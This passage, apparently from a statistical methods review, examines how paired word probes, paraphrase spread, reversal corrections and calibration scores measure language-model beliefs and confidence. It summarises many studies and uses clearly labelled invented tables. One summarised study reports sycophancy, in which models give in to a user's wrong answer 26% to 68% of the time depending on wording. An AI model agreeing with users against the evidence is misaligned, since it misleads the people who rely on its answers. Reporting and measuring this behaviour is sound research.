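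A further experiment supports measuring the probability of a single word rather than a whole sentence. In one example, the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween", but not after a remark that Anna was a cute child. Words like "beak" were more probable after the sensible context in 90% to 99% of cases, while whole sentences were more probable in only 76% to 84%. After the unexpected "beak", a model's predictions adjust quickly, so the rest of the sentence becomes likely in either context.

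This is good evidence for putting the contrast in one word, but the experiment removes the influence of word frequency by comparing the same word in two contexts, whereas LoID compares two words in one context. The reversal correction combines the approaches by comparing how the probability of each word changes between the claim and its reversal.

In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2026), Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain why such controls matter. On their theory, a sentence's probability depends on how likely someone is to express its message and on whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. For instance, GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message removes most of the message's influence.

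The researchers tested the theory on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. On the standard English pairs, the models preferred the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. When they mixed the sentences together and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by probability, no version of the score had an AUROC above 0.75.

Researchers who study beliefs can't use this control fully. A grammarian can vary the grammar and keep the message constant, but swapping "positive" for "negative" changes the message. The difference in probability therefore reflects how often people say each message as well as whether the model treats that message as true.

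Asking a model to compare two claims directly also affects the result. When Catalán Gris and Gerdes showed GPT-5.2 a true claim beside a false alternative, it chose the true claim 80.9% of the time when that claim came first and 78.3% when it came second. Its accuracy on single claims was 72.1%. They warn that the paired and single-claim figures aren't directly comparable, because choosing the better of two claims is easier than judging one.

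Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, gives an estimate of how much easier it is to judge pairs than single claims. It assumes that each claim produces a noisy impression of truth, which the judge compares with a threshold. If the noise is normally distributed, GPT-5.2's results on single claims would predict about 85% accuracy on pairs, so the rise to around 80% doesn't require extra knowledge. A reluctance to accept claims lowers the score on single true claims but largely cancels out when the model has to pick one of two.

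Forced choices also produce preferences where there should be none. When both claims were true and unrelated, GPT-5.2 chose the second 61% of the time. Likewise, a paired probe always gives a score, even if the model has no view.

### Beliefs put there by training

Another way to check the method is to give a model a belief and see whether the comparison detects it. In October 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues did something close to this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained six versions of each of ten open models, which had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Each version learned from about 340 short reactions to everyday events, written as if by someone who believed they were worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. Words naming these beliefs appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

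The researchers then used a questionnaire with 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Their main results come from 60 situations about things the training had not covered, such as how the person would cope or why an event had happened.

Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Training raised the share for the trained belief by 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Training changed more than how gloomy or cheerful the replies were. Among replies with the same tone as the trained belief, 46% to 52% expressed that belief, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

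Training also made the "incapable" versions choose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" ones on factual questions that both could answer. This makes it more likely that the probabilities reflected something other than a preference for certain phrases.

But some of the shifts occurred without the corresponding belief. When the researchers trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies, choices of "worthy" rose by 13.9 to 24.4 points. Training on "worthy" reactions added another 5.0 to 16.7 points. The total rise was therefore much larger than the effect of the belief.

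The study also shows a risk in the content-free correction. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score after a neutral opening in Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. They conclude that the belief was largely independent of the situation. Someone who feels incapable may feel that way whatever has happened, so subtracting the response to a neutral opening can remove the belief along with the bias. The risk is smaller for hypertension, because a sentence containing only "N/A" doesn't suggest strokes.

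This still only partly supports paired probes, because the questionnaire compares six full replies rather than two words. The researchers also had no separate measure of how strongly each model should hold its new belief, so we can't tell from the results whether the size of a score is right.

### An experiment for one pair of words

To test whether the answers "positive" and "negative" measure a claim, a researcher could train two copies of a model on opposite invented facts. One copy's training texts would state that people who take velorin, a made-up drug, get a certain disease more often, and the other's would state that they get it less often. The texts would otherwise match, and neither set would contain the words "positive" or "negative". Using many such drugs, the researcher could give each copy equal numbers of increases and decreases, so that training didn't create a general preference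 for either word.

The researcher would then run the original and reversed probes on both copies. These scores are invented:

| What the copy learned | Score, risk of the disease | Score, chance of avoiding the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Velorin raises the risk | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| Velorin lowers the risk | 0.70 | 2.10 |

Within each column, the sentence and the answer words are identical and only the learned fact differs, so half the difference between the copies is the effect of the fact. This effect is 0.40 in both columns. The average of each column is the word bias, which is 1.10 for the original sentence and 1.70 for the reversal. Because these biases differ, the reversal correction applied to the top copy alone would give b = 0.10 instead of 0.40.

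Direct questions about velorin would show whether each copy had learned its fact. If both had, but their probe scores were the same, the word pair would be measuring something other than the claim. The researcher should also include good outcomes, such as higher crop yields, to find out whether the model takes "positive" to mean "good". Varying the share of texts that report an increase, say from 60% to 90%, would show whether the size of the score depends on the strength of the evidence or only on its direction.

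## Where differences between phrasings come from

Reversing a claim shows how strongly a model favours one answer word whatever the claim is. It doesn't explain why the five invented scores for hypertension run from 0.69 to 2.30 when the claim and the answer words stay the same. To separate the possible causes, it helps to write each score as a sum of four parts:

score = b + a + t + i

As before, b is the model's view of the claim, and a is a bias that every template shares, such as a general preference for "positive". The template effect, t, is the amount by which one wording raises or lowers the score for every claim. The interaction, i, is the further effect of that wording on this particular claim. The template effects average zero because a includes anything that all the templates have in common.

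Only t and i change from one template to the next, so the paraphrase spread is the standard deviation of t + i and does not depend on a or b. This means the spread can't reveal a false belief. If a model had learned that hypertension prevents strokes, the error would be in b, which is the same in every template.

### Template effects and interactions

To tell how much of a claim's spread is t and how much is i, a researcher has to run the same templates on other claims. The table adds two more invented claims about the risk of stroke.

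| Claim | Impact | Relationship | Role | Considering | Correlation | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 2.30 | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| Smoking | 3.00 | 2.20 | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 2.10 | 0.69 |
| Exercise | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.70 | −0.60 | −1.40 | −0.70 | 0.54 |
| Template effect | 0.86 | −0.04 | −0.24 | 0.20 | −0.78 | | |

Each template effect is the average of its column minus the average of all 15 scores, which is 0.94. "The impact of" raises the score for all three claims and "The correlation between" lowers it. Subtracting the template effects from the hypertension scores leaves 1.44, 1.43, 1.34, 1.41 and 1.47, with a spread of only 0.05. (This is a little too small, because with three claims each one has a large say in the template effects. With fifty it would hardly matter.)

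So nearly all of the 0.60 comes from template effects and would appear for almost any claim. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues want the spread to give wider priors to features on which the model is inconsistent. Only the interaction can do that, because a template effect widens every prior by about the same amount, however much the model has learned about the feature.

The sum also assumes that each template adds the same amount to every score. Some templates might instead multiply the model's view, b, because the model uses "positive" and "negative" more decisively after them. Suppose three templates multiply b by 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A weak view of 0.2 has a spread of 0.1, and a strong view of 2.0 has a spread of 1.0. The model would look most uncertain about the claims on which its view is strongest. In a table like the one above, this would appear as an interaction, because changing the template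 would move the scores of strongly positive and strongly negative claims in opposite directions.

### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation of 0.60 measures how much the score varies with the wording. Adding more templates of the same kind gives a better estimate of this figure but doesn't systematically lower it.

The standard error of the mean estimates how far the average over these five templates might be from the average over all the templates the researcher could have written. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of templates, which here is 0.60 / √5, or 0.27. With 20 templates it would be 0.13, and with 500 it would be 0.03. The calculation assumes that the templates are a random sample of possible wordings, which they rarely are.

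LoID uses the standard deviation, which at least doesn't shrink toward zero as the number of sentences grows. If it used the standard error, a researcher could make the prior as narrow as they liked by writing more sentences, without learning anything more about strokes.

But neither figure measures distance from the truth. If the templates are a random sample, the expected squared error of the average is

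squared error = (shared error)² + (standard deviation)² / number of templates

where the shared error is everything that separates the long-run average from the right value, including word bias and false beliefs. Take the word bias of 1.10 from the earlier reversal example and suppose that it is the only shared error. With 5 templates, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 1.13. With 500, it is 1.10. The standard error has fallen by 90% and the average is almost exactly as wrong as before.

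### Two probabilities from the same five scores

The average score of 1.42 corresponds to a share of 0.81 for "positive". If this share is a credence, the model gives an 81% chance that hypertension raises the risk of stroke. But a Normal prior with mean 1.42 and standard deviation 0.60 has 99% of its probability above zero, so the same five sentences seem to support two quite different degrees of confidence in this claim.

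The 0.81 depends only on the average. It treats the score as the odds that the claim is true. The 0.99 treats the score as an estimate of the effect's size and the spread as the likely error in that estimate. It therefore depends on how many standard deviations the average is from zero, in this case about 2.4. The other rows in this table show how the two can move separately:

| Average score | Spread | Share of "positive" | Prior probability of a positive effect |
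|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 1.42 | 1.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 2.84 | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The two probabilities would agree for hypertension only if the spread were 1.65, nearly three times its actual size. In the third row, the model's probabilities are close to even on every template, but the regression's prior would put almost all its probability on a positive effect. The bottom row is the hypertension example with the temperature halved, which changes the share but not the prior probability.

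0.99 is roughly the probability that the model would again prefer "positive" if the researcher wrote another template of the same kind. It is somewhat too high, because five scores give only a rough estimate of the average and the spread. Allowing for this with a t-distribution lowers it to about 0.95. But this probability only predicts the model's next answer, and a model with a firm misconception would be just as predictable.

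### Wording as a share of the variation in right answers

Measuring the spread doesn't require knowing which answers are right. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) proposed a measure that does. They call it paraphrastic consistency, and it is the chance that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong.

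Suppose a model answers a share θ of a problem's paraphrases correctly. If a researcher draws two paraphrases at random, the chance that both are right is θ², and the chance that both are wrong is (1 − θ)². Adding these and averaging over all the problems gives

consistency = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ)

The quantity θ(1 − θ) is the variance of a score that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only the wording changes within a problem, so the average of θ(1 − θ) across problems is the variance due to wording. Consistency is therefore 1 minus twice that variance.

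If A is the model's overall accuracy, the total variance of the scores is A(1 − A). It consists of the variance due to wording plus the variance between problems, some of which are harder than others. The share due to wording is then

wording share = (1 − consistency) / (2 × A × (1 − A))

Three invented models with 80% accuracy show the range:

| Pattern of right answers | Consistency | Wording share |
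|---|---|---|
| 80% of problems always right, 20% always wrong | 1.00 | 0% |
| Half the problems always right, half right in 60% of wordings | 0.76 | 75% |
| Every problem right in 80% of wordings | 0.68 | 100% |

Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 problems. In one type of problem, the model judges whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. On one set of these, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, had an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%, so wording accounted for about 38% of the variance in whether its answers were correct. A version of GPT-3 had a similar consistency, 88.0%, but an accuracy of only 51.3%, which is close to guessing. Wording accounted for only about 24% of its variance, so a low share doesn't show that a model is competent. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on 5% of the examples or fewer, it was highly consistent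 because it gave every problem the same answer.

This measure can also give a different result from the paraphrase spread. All five templates for hypertension favour "positive", so every answer is correct and consistency is 1, even though the spread is 0.60. Srikanth and colleagues deliberately measured correctness instead of confidence because, they argue, low confidence may mean either that the model didn't understand the sentence or that it understood but couldn't work out the answer. A log-odds score near zero is ambiguous in the same way.

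### Separating wording from chance

Some disagreement between paraphrases isn't caused by wording, because a model that samples its words at random can give different answers to the same sentence. Paired probes avoid this noise, but studies of written answers have to account for it.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed this noise by making 13 models always choose the most probable next token. They used two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). Besides accuracy, they report two mismatch rates: how often the result for the original question differs from the most common result across its wordings, and how often two randomly chosen wordings give different results. The table shows GPT-4.1 and a much smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B.

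| Model and question set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrases | Original differs from majority | Two random wordings differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 21.8% | 22% |
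| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 19% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, GSM8K | 83.1% | 77.4% | 11.4% | 16% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MATH-500 | 80.7% | 73.5% | 11.9% | 11% |

Accuracy changes much less than individual answers do, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B's majority answers were right exactly as often as its original ones, yet the two differed on 23.1% of the questions. The paper's flip rates imply that the model lost right answers on about 5.7% of the questions and gained them on another 5.7%. The other half of the mismatches were between a wrong answer and "not attempted", which is also a possible result on the factual questions.

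For the mathematics problems, where answers are scored only as right or wrong, the last column is 1 minus paraphrastic consistency. The formula above gives a wording share of about 43% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K.

Some of that share probably comes from faulty paraphrases. All 13 models did worse on the GSM8K paraphrases, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points, and such a uniform drop suggests that some paraphrases changed the problem. When people checked 380 of the pairs, they agreed with the automatic filter on 92.4%. The researchers then kept only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The first mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Bad paraphrases may account for a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency in the two stronger models, but very little of it in the weaker one.

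Choosing the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling but can exaggerate small changes. If "positive" has a 51% share after one template and 49% after another, the model's answer flips, although the log-odds change by only 0.08.

Conversely, a model's probabilities can change with the wording while its accuracy barely changes. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven small models, again without random sampling, whether sentences from medical abstracts stated a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Each sentence had five paraphrases. Accuracy on the originals and the paraphrases differed by at most 1.3 points, but in five of the models, the entropy of the probabilities over the four options differed by more than chance would explain.

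This is weaker evidence than it seems, because guessing would give 25% accuracy and the models scored between 17.5% and 32.8% overall, so they had hardly any accuracy to lose. The shared part of the score is easier to see, because on 60% to 75% of the questions, depending on the model, most paraphrases drew the same wrong answer. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues suggest that these questions are inherently ambiguous, but a fixed preference for one of the options would also produce this pattern.

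Another way to deal with noise is to keep it and estimate its size. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. They asked five models questions about images while a user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a bare statement, a belief, a firm conviction, an expert's judgement or the view of other people. In a check on wording, they wrote each kind of pressure in four ways and collected 7,134 responses. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates how much each source contributes to the log-odds of giving in:

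| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Questions | 2.26 |
| Models | 1.43 |
| Kinds of pressure | 0.94 |
| Wordings of the same kind | 0.45 |

The differences between kinds of pressure were 2.1 times as large as those between paraphrases, or 4.4 times as large when measured as variance. Wording therefore mattered, but less than what the user claimed as support.

Wording still mattered enough to mislead anyone who used a single phrasing. Models gave in to "I am absolutely convinced the answer is..." 26.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the original wordings of each kind of pressure. The other three expressions of conviction had rates of 33.9% to 35.6%, and the average rate was higher for conviction than for belief (32.7% against 27.8%), though the difference was too small to be sure of. Among bare statements, the rate was 47.3% for "It's..." and 68.3% for "The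 correct answer is...". Each rate averages over more than 350 responses, so random variation alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap.

### Paraphrases that don't mean the same thing

Islam and colleagues separated differences in meaning from differences in wording, so they could compare the two. LoID's templates differ in both meaning and wording, since some are about causes and others about correlations.

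For example, people with grey hair have more strokes because they are older, but grey hair doesn't cause strokes. A model that had learned both facts would complete the correlation template with "positive", but nothing it had learned would favor either word after the impact template. Its scores would vary widely between templates, and LoID would treat this variation as uncertainty even though the model had made no mistake.

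Choosing one meaning for all ten templates isn't simple either, because a regression coefficient may not match what any of them asks about. It describes how the outcome varies with one feature while the other features in the regression stay fixed. The coefficient for grey hair should be close to zero if the regression includes age, as the causal question would suggest, and positive if it doesn't, like the correlation, so the right template depends on which other columns the data set has.

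A researcher can check whether differences in meaning are responsible by grouping the templates by meaning. In the hypertension example, the three causal templates ("impact", "role" and "considering") average 1.67 and the other two average 1.04. But the spread within the causal group is 0.60, so differences in meaning can't fully explain the variation. With only two or three templates in each group, even the gap of 0.63 between the averages could easily be due to the particular wordings chosen.

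The size of the spread also depends on who writes the paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues had people rewrite sentences while looking at the whole problem. They allowed small additions that left the answer unchanged, so "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". They also had two language models paraphrase the same sentences without seeing the rest of the problem. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and grammar than the models' did, and RoBERTa was less consistent on the human ones in three of the four sets of problems.

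Faghih and colleagues set stricter rules. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write the paraphrases and judge whether they were equivalent, and a second program to check that each version implied the other. Srikanth and colleagues had considered a check of this kind and found it too strict. Loose rules inflate the spread by letting in changes of meaning, but strict rules can remove unusual wordings that would have changed the model's answer, so Faghih and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds.

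A researcher who wanted a small spread could get one by writing "The impact of", "The effect of" and "The influence of". The spread would be correct for those sentences, but it would reflect the choice of templates as much as the model.

### Crossing every claim with every template

The best remedy is to run every claim through every template, as in the table of three claims above. Most of the studies in this section gave each question its own paraphrases, so we can't tell a wording that always raises scores from one that suits a particular question. LoID uses the same templates for every feature in a data set, so its existing scores could be used to separate template effects from interactions.

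Crossing also makes comparisons between claims much more precise. Smoking scores higher than hypertension on all five templates, by 0.70, 0.81, 0.60, 0.79 and 0.51. The average difference is 0.68, with a standard error of 0.06. If the researcher had used five different templates for each claim, with the same averages and spreads, the standard error would be 0.41, and the difference could easily be due to the wording. Any word bias that affects both claims equally also cancels.

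A good design would include dozens of claims and their reversals, with several templates for each meaning, all written before anyone sees the scores. The researcher could then report the word bias, the template effects and the interactions separately, and check whether the interactions are larger for obscure claims than for familiar ones. If they aren't, the spread depends little on the model's knowledge.

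The researcher shouldn't use the spread left after removing the template effects as the width of a prior. For hypertension, that width would be 0.05, and the regression would start with a 95% range of 1.32 to 1.52 for the coefficient. The remaining spread is a cleaner measure of how the model responds to wording, but the prior's width also has to allow for word bias, false beliefs and the doubtful step from the odds of a word to the size of an effect.

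## Does agreement across phrasings predict being right?

How far a prior should allow for false beliefs depends on how often a model is wrong in every wording. A claim can be stable or unstable across templates, and the model can be right or wrong about it, which gives four cases. The scores in this table are invented:

| Case | Belief strength | Paraphrase spread | True effect | Result in the regression |
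|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 1.40 | 0.20 | Positive | The narrow prior helps |
| Stable and wrong | 1.40 | 0.20 | Negative | The narrow prior holds the coefficient on the wrong side of zero |
| Unstable and right | 0.50 | 1.50 | Positive | The wide prior adds little |
| Unstable and wrong | 0.50 | 1.50 | Negative | The data easily correct the wide prior |

The stable error does the most damage, and the spread gives no sign of it because the error is the same in every template.

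Agreement across wordings is a good guide to being right when stable errors are rare, which depends on the questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer across six wordings for about 70% to 85% of multiple-choice questions. Faghih and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1 show how much the accuracy of stable answers can vary. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, 85% of the results were the same in every wording, and the most common result was wrong for only 6.4% of the problems, so at least 92% of the stable results were right. On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, 70% of the results were stable, but accuracy averaged only 37.4% over all the wordings, so at most 53% of the stable results were right.

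Some of the others were refusals, but GPT-4.1 left only about a tenth of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, so it was probably wrong in every wording on at least a fifth of them, though not always with the same wrong answer.

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied stable errors using repeated answers to one wording instead of paraphrases. For each question they took the model's most probable answer and 15 randomly sampled ones, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested how well various methods separate right answers from errors, including semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups.

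Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. A value below 0.5 means that the errors tended to have lower entropy than the right answers. This is possible because the right answers sometimes varied, while the self-consistent errors by definition did not.

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this pattern continues, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

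A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues combined an internal probe of the answering model with a probe of another model that read the same answer. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Researchers could similarly run a paired probe on two unrelated models, although a misconception common in training text might affect both. Asking neighbouring questions, as Xu and colleagues did, or adding related sentences, as Wu and colleagues did, may expose other stable errors.

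### Turning agreement into a confidence score

Kissling and colleagues tested whether paraphrases can give a model calibrated confidence in facts. They used 7,731 facts covering 60 relations, such as place of death, with five templates per relation. Three came from the earlier BEAR collection, and ChatGPT wrote the other two.

For each fact, they completed the template with every candidate answer, giving sentences such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They then applied a softmax to the sentences' log-probabilities to give each candidate a share of the total probability. This extends the paired probe to more than two endings. One-to-one relations had 60 candidates and the others had 6.5 on average.

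Two of the confidence measures need only one template:

base confidence = largest share

margin = largest share − second-largest share

Two others combine all five:

vote share = number of templates that give the chosen answer / 5

average confidence = sum of the base confidences of those templates / 5

Templates that give a different answer add nothing to the average, so disagreement lowers it. The last measure uses entropy. For each distinct answer, the researchers average the base confidences of the templates that gave it, then rescale these averages to add up to 1. If *q* is the rescaled value for an answer,

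entropy confidence = 1 + sum over answers of *q* × log *q*

When the templates disagree, the paper's rule is to choose the answer with the lowest base confidence. This odd choice affects the results. In an invented example, four templates give "Afghanistan" with base confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the fifth gives "Iran" with 0.50, so the rule chooses "Iran".

| Measure | Iran (the paper's rule) | Afghanistan (majority vote) |
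|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average confidence | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Entropy confidence | 0.33 | 0.33 |

These are the results for five of the 25 models in the paper's main table, with lower values better throughout:

| Model | Calibration error: base | Calibration error: margin | Calibration error: average | Calibration error: entropy | Brier: base | Brier: vote share | Brier: average | Brier: entropy |
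|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-6.7b | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 | 0.138 | 0.187 | 0.191 | 0.110 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.371 | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.433 | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 | 0.316 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 | 0.436 | 0.185 | 0.117 | 0.084 | 0.370 |
| BERT-large | 0.452 | 0.302 | 0.198 | 0.125 | 0.373 | 0.310 | 0.196 | 0.223 |

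Average confidence beat base confidence on both metrics in all 25 models, often by a lot. But not all of the improvement comes from the paraphrases. The models were overconfident on a single template, so any measure that lowers confidence tends to help. The margin lowers confidence without using paraphrases, and it achieved much of the same reduction in calibration error. For Llama-3.1-8B, the margin slightly outperformed average confidence.

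The rule for choosing an answer can also make average confidence look better than it should. In the example, the right answer is Afghanistan. Choosing it with a confidence of 0.60 gives a squared error of 0.16, whereas choosing Iran with 0.10 gives 0.01, so the wrong answer gets the better Brier score. The columns for base and average confidence therefore cover different sets of answers, and part of the difference between their scores may come from choosing answers that are easy to doubt.

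Comparing average confidence with vote share is fairer because both are scored on the same chosen answers. Average confidence had the lower Brier score in every model, which supports the researchers' conclusion that simple agreement is not enough to capture a model's confidence. For example, if five templates agree but each has a base confidence of only 0.30, the vote share is 1 and the average is 0.30.

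The poor entropy results are evidence against the entropy formula more than against agreement in general. For gemma-3-12b, entropy confidence had a Brier score of 0.370, compared with 0.117 for vote share. Both measures equal 1 when all five templates agree, so the gap must come from facts on which the templates disagree. For each of those facts, the entropy formula gives every answer the same confidence, regardless of how many templates voted for it. With natural logarithms, it even gives a negative confidence, −0.10, when three answers tie.

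Calibration was also better in models that knew more of the facts. The researchers find this concerning because it suggests that the improvement comes mainly from higher accuracy rather than better-matched confidence. A model that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.30 if it is right 60% of the time, but 0.10 if right 80% of the time. Good calibration on familiar facts is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on obscure ones.

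The number of candidate answers also affects calibration error. On a second data set with four options per question, the error for base confidence averaged 0.475 in the left-to-right models, against 0.213 on the main set. When the researchers cut the candidates for one-to-one relations to five, models of similar accuracy had nearly the same calibration error on both data sets. In the larger models, the error stopped changing once there were 15 to 20 options. A paired probe has only two options, so the low errors in the table may not apply to it.

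### A new wording or another sample

Paraphrases cost extra runs, and a researcher could spend those runs on repeated answers to one question instead. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the two options for models that choose their words with some randomness. They split the variation among a model's answers into a part due to sampling and a part due to wording:

total variance = average variance within each wording + variance between the wordings' averages

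For example, an answer might score 1 if it names a particular person and 0 otherwise. Suppose one wording produces 1, 1, 1, 1 and another produces 1, 1, 0, 0. The variances within the wordings are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The wordings' averages are 1 and 0.5, and the variance between them is 0.0625. The total variance is 0.1875, a third of which is due to wording.

Real answers aren't 1 or 0, so the researchers represented each answer as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then added up the variance of each number across answers. Small differences in meaning add little to the total.

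They gave GPT-3.5 a fixed budget of 6 or 12 answers per question, divided the budget between paraphrases and repeats in different ways, and used the total variance to predict which answers were wrong. The table shows AUROC on 1,000 questions from each of two sets:

| Paraphrases | Answers to each | Total answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
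| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

One answer to each of six paraphrases did slightly better than twelve answers to a single wording, at half the cost. The reason is that all the answers to one wording share whatever effect that wording has. If the paraphrases are a random sample, the random error in a model's average answer has

variance = wording variance / number of paraphrases + sampling variance / number of answers

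With 12 answers, the second term is the same however the researcher divides them among paraphrases, but the first term is one-sixth as large with six paraphrases as with one. For a paired probe, the second term is zero, so every extra run should use a new template.

The advantage of using several paraphrases depends on the model. With 12 answers on TriviaQA, using six paraphrases instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 in Llama 2 Chat, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 in the base model, which had no assistant training. On Natural Questions, the base model's AUROC barely changed (0.778 and 0.779). Cox and colleagues suggest that assistant training made the chat model more sensitive to wording.

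The split also requires enough answers per wording. Even if wording had no effect, averages of a few random answers would differ by chance. The researchers calculate that wording would then still appear to account for 50% of the variance with two answers per wording, and 16.7% with six. The Llama models' figures with two answers were 52.8% to 54.6%, barely above this baseline. With six they were 25.5% to 38.0%, so wording clearly had some effect.

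These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing did worse on average than repeating the question. Different baselines may explain part of the conflict. When Cox and colleagues compared ways of varying the prompt, they repeated a randomly chosen paraphrase, so a bad paraphrase could hurt the baseline too. Wu and colleagues repeated the original question, which contains no paraphrasing errors. The studies also used different models, and those in the Cox study are now old.

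Cox and colleagues describe their AUROC results as calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking. Halving every confidence score would turn 80% into 40% and leave AUROC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the two properties for this reason and warns that agreement scores can rank answers well without being calibrated. Agreement scores are also coarse, since a vote share across five templates can only be a multiple of 20%.

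### Stable probabilities that need correcting

Calibration is easiest to test when the correct probability is known exactly. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) simulated 520 scenarios in which the evidence determines the probability of each of three possible states. Dixon gave the evidence to two small OpenAI models and compared their output probabilities with the exact ones.

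The method first groups phrases that have the same meaning and adds their probabilities. In a medical example, one prompt might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times. A score based on a single pair of words, such as "positive" and "negative", misses any probability that moves to a synonym such as "harmful".

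Dixon then rescales the totals to add up to 1 and corrects them with a formula fitted to 240 scenarios whose exact probabilities are known. For two states, the correction would be

corrected log-odds = intercept + slope × raw log-odds

and for three states Dixon fits two such log-ratios together.

Paraphrasing made little difference to two models' estimates in a test on 24 scenarios. The estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states, without changing the information, lowered these figures to 70.8% and 81.3%. Estimates could also be stable because a model ignores the evidence, but when a separate test replaced one piece of evidence with contradictory information, they moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of cases.

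The models' raw probabilities were useless as a measure of uncertainty. Dixon found that their entropy had a correlation of about −0.001 with the entropy of the exact probabilities. After calibration, the correlation was 0.742.

A constant bias towards one answer would be enough to produce such a result. In this invented example with two states, the bias adds 2.20 to every log-odds score:

| Correct probability | Model's probability | Correct entropy | Model's entropy |
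|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The model looks most uncertain in the top row, where the evidence is fairly clear, and fairly confident in the middle row, where the evidence is evenly balanced. The correlation between the two entropies is −0.10. Subtracting 2.20 from each score would recover the correct probabilities exactly, but finding that number requires knowing some of the correct probabilities already.

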